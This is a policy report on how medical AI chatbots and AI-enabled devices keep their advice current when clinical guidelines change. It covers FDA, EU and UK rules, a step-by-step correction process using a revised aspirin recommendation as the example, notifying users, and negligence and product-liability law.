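Doctors can review the basis for a recommendation to check whether a source supports it, but outdated advice can pass that check. The FDA suggests identifying guidelines "with the date or version", which helps if the doctor knows that a newer version exists. In several of its examples, the FDA also assumes that the guidelines or drug labels are current, but its recommendations aren't binding and don't specify how quickly developers should replace an old guideline.

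The guidance itself is a small example of the problem. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January, so a register that recorded only the month wouldn't show which version was current.

It is less clear whether general chatbots count as medical devices. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A company's stated purpose helps determine whether software is a device, but it may not settle the question. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's August paper doesn't resolve which generative AI functions count as devices.

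The FDA has made planned updates easier for software that is a medical device. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains. A developer could propose a plan to replace a guideline whenever the issuing society revises it and then rerun a fixed test, but the guidance doesn't require this.

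The August 2026 discussion paper addresses the problem more directly. According to Innolitics, it treats false confidence about outdated information as a safety failure and includes knowledge of current guidelines among the skills to test. It also discusses repeating the tests after release, having clinicians review samples of real answers, and watching for drift in performance. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for monitoring. But the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the paper is for discussion only and doesn't change policy.

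Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Formal policy could take months or years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance came years after a 2021 action plan.

Under existing rules, new checks usually follow a change to a device's design. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, warns that generative AI can drift without such a change. Even a device that doesn't drift can give outdated advice after a guideline changes, and repeating the original test with its old answer key wouldn't reveal the problem.

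#### European Union

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a product also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so a chatbot isn't covered merely because people ask it about their health. Manufacturers of medical software must monitor it throughout its life, follow the relevant literature and keep their clinical evaluation up to date. If they find a safety problem, they must correct it. A major guideline change could therefore oblige a manufacturer to act, but the regulation doesn't list guideline changes as a trigger or set a deadline for responding to them.

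The AI Act adds its own requirements. After a political agreement in May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing considered it settled that AI medical devices can fall under the Act's high-risk rules. The industry group MedTech Europe notes that these devices also remain subject to the device regulations. The high-risk rules include monitoring after sale, but they won't apply to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports.

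Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The unfinished standards could still define how to monitor a medical AI, including how to handle a revised guideline.

The Act already requires providers of general chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and developers of general-purpose models to document those models. Neither duty requires medical answers to be current.

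#### United Kingdom

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, takes a similar approach to intended purpose. In 2023 it said that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted or directed towards medical use probably is one. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents, though the rules don't specifically mention guideline revisions.

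In its evidence standards framework for digital health products, NICE asks companies to show that they keep health information accurate and up to date, with experts reviewing it at set intervals, such as every year. The NHS can use the framework when choosing products, but the framework isn't law. With yearly reviews, an answer could also stay wrong for almost 12 months if the medical advice changed the day after a review.

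### What providers disclose

No major provider of health AI seems to publish measurements of how long it takes to correct an answer after a guideline revision or a retraction. Providers more often publish a model's knowledge cutoff or describe the sources it searches. If a provider promises to add new papers every day, users still can't tell how quickly it removes old ones.

MIT Technology Review informally tested Consensus before and after the company added retraction data. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how long a new retraction takes to be reflected in the answers, but the test didn't time that delay.

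A company that builds a medical tool may not know when the model behind it changes. The FDA's August paper suggests a voluntary file in which model developers could confidentially describe their training data and promise to give notice of updates. The paper acknowledges, in a passage Innolitics quotes, that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such details.

Innolitics advises companies to arrange to be notified of changes and to keep using the same version of the model. Keeping the same version prevents unexpected changes, but it also keeps the model's old medical knowledge in place, so the company would still have to supply new guidelines separately.

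### A working process for corrections

Suppose the Task Force changes its aspirin advice on 1 March 2027. A provider could handle the change in seven steps.

1. **Subscribe.** The provider keeps a register of the recommendations that matter most and follows announcements from the bodies that issued them. It also checks the studies it cites against retraction databases.
2. **Confirm.** A clinician compares the two versions and records what changed, for whom and from what date. She marks a draft as a draft and leaves the current answer in place.
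3. **Find the affected answers.** A chatbot writes new answers each time, so there is no stored text to look up. The provider needs a set of questions that the change should affect, worded in many ways, and some that it shouldn't.
4. **Block or correct.** The provider removes the old statement from searches about present advice and gives the model the new one. Until that works, the AI tells users that the advice has changed and links to the new statement. The old version stays available, with its end date, for questions about the past.
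5. **Retest.** The provider runs both sets of questions. Advice for people who have already had a heart attack, for example, should be the same as before.
6. **Log the version.** With each answer, the provider records the date, the model and the documents it used.
7. **Measure the delay.** The clock starts when the authority publishes the change and stops when the answers pass the retest.

The number of people who get old advice in the meantime is roughly the number of outdated answers per day times the delay in days. If a chatbot gives 300 outdated answers a day and the full correction takes 20 days, 6,000 people get the old advice. If the provider blocks those answers after two days, the number falls to 600, even if the full correction takes 20 days. Speed therefore matters most in the first four steps.

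Guideline bodies could shorten the delay by publishing each change in machine-readable form, stating which patients it covers and its start and end dates. NICE's COVID-19 team took an average of 29 days to publish an update after deciding on it, so an AI provider that took another month would roughly double the wait.

The provider should also repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, because a new model may bring back the old advice. Covington reports that the FDA expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished product even when another company supplies the model, so the manufacturer can't leave this test to its supplier.

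### People who have already received the advice

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, seven months after the Task Force replaced its 2016 aspirin grades, so any answer that presented those grades as current was already out of date. If ChatGPT told a 62-year-old woman in June 2023 that the Task Force left the decision about taking aspirin to her, its provider made an error and has a good reason to tell her, especially if she started aspirin because of that answer.

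A doctor who advised a 55-year-old man to start aspirin in 2018 was following the official recommendation. The man is about 63 now, but the D grade concerns starting aspirin, so telling him that "aspirin is no longer recommended at your age" would be wrong and could be dangerous. It would be reasonable to tell him that the advice has changed and that he should discuss it at his next appointment, without stopping aspirin in the meantime.

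Drug recalls show how to warn people without causing further harm. When manufacturers recalled some valsartan blood-pressure tablets in 2018 because of an impurity, the FDA told patients to keep taking them until they had a replacement, since stopping suddenly could be riskier. But a recall usually concerns a faulty product, whereas a change in the aspirin advice doesn't mean anything is wrong with the tablets. Safety letters to doctors are a closer match for most guideline changes, because the doctor can work out which patients the change affects.

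American product law offers a useful test for when to send a warning. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of legal principles that not every state follows, describes when a seller should warn people after a sale. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk and be able to identify the people at risk. Those people must be unlikely to know about the risk already, and able to receive the warning and act on it. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

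A chatbot's provider could often meet these conditions when the chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose to users with accounts, but would rarely meet them when the strength of a recommendation has changed slightly. Messaging users about every change would also teach them to ignore the important messages.

Privacy also limits how providers can notify people of corrections. A provider has to keep and search users' health conversations to find the people who asked about aspirin. The person who asked may not be the patient, and a notice on a shared phone could reveal an illness to someone else. Providers could let users opt in to alerts on particular subjects, or show the correction when someone reopens the old conversation. These options would miss some people, but they avoid searching the chats of anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

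### How the law judges advice that was once correct

Courts generally judge medical advice by what a competent professional should have known when giving it. In the classic English case, *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), Lord Denning wrote that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." Two men had been paralysed in 1947 after spinal anaesthetics, which the court believed had been contaminated through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules. The men lost because doctors didn't generally know of that danger until 1951.

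By that reasoning, a doctor who followed the 2016 aspirin grades in 2018 would not have been negligent merely because the Task Force changed them in 2022. A provider could make the same defence for an AI answer that was correct when it was given, and a log of the version used would help prove it. The defence wouldn't cover the same answer repeated a year after the change, but if the answer was given the day after, a court might ask whether the provider had had reasonable time to react.

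A duty to warn can also arise after treatment. In *Tresemer v. Barke* (1978), a California patient alleged that her doctor had fitted a contraceptive device, later learned that it was dangerous and failed to warn her. The appeal court held that she could sue for the failure to warn. It relied partly on the doctor-patient relationship, and it is unclear whether courts would find a similar one between a chatbot's provider and a user.

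The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect comes from the lack of an update needed for safety, a manufacturer that still controls the software can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe at first.

It's unclear whether outdated medical advice counts as such a defect, because the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous law on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's provider could argue that the chatbot's answers are information too, while an injured patient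 could reply that the software's purpose is to produce those answers.
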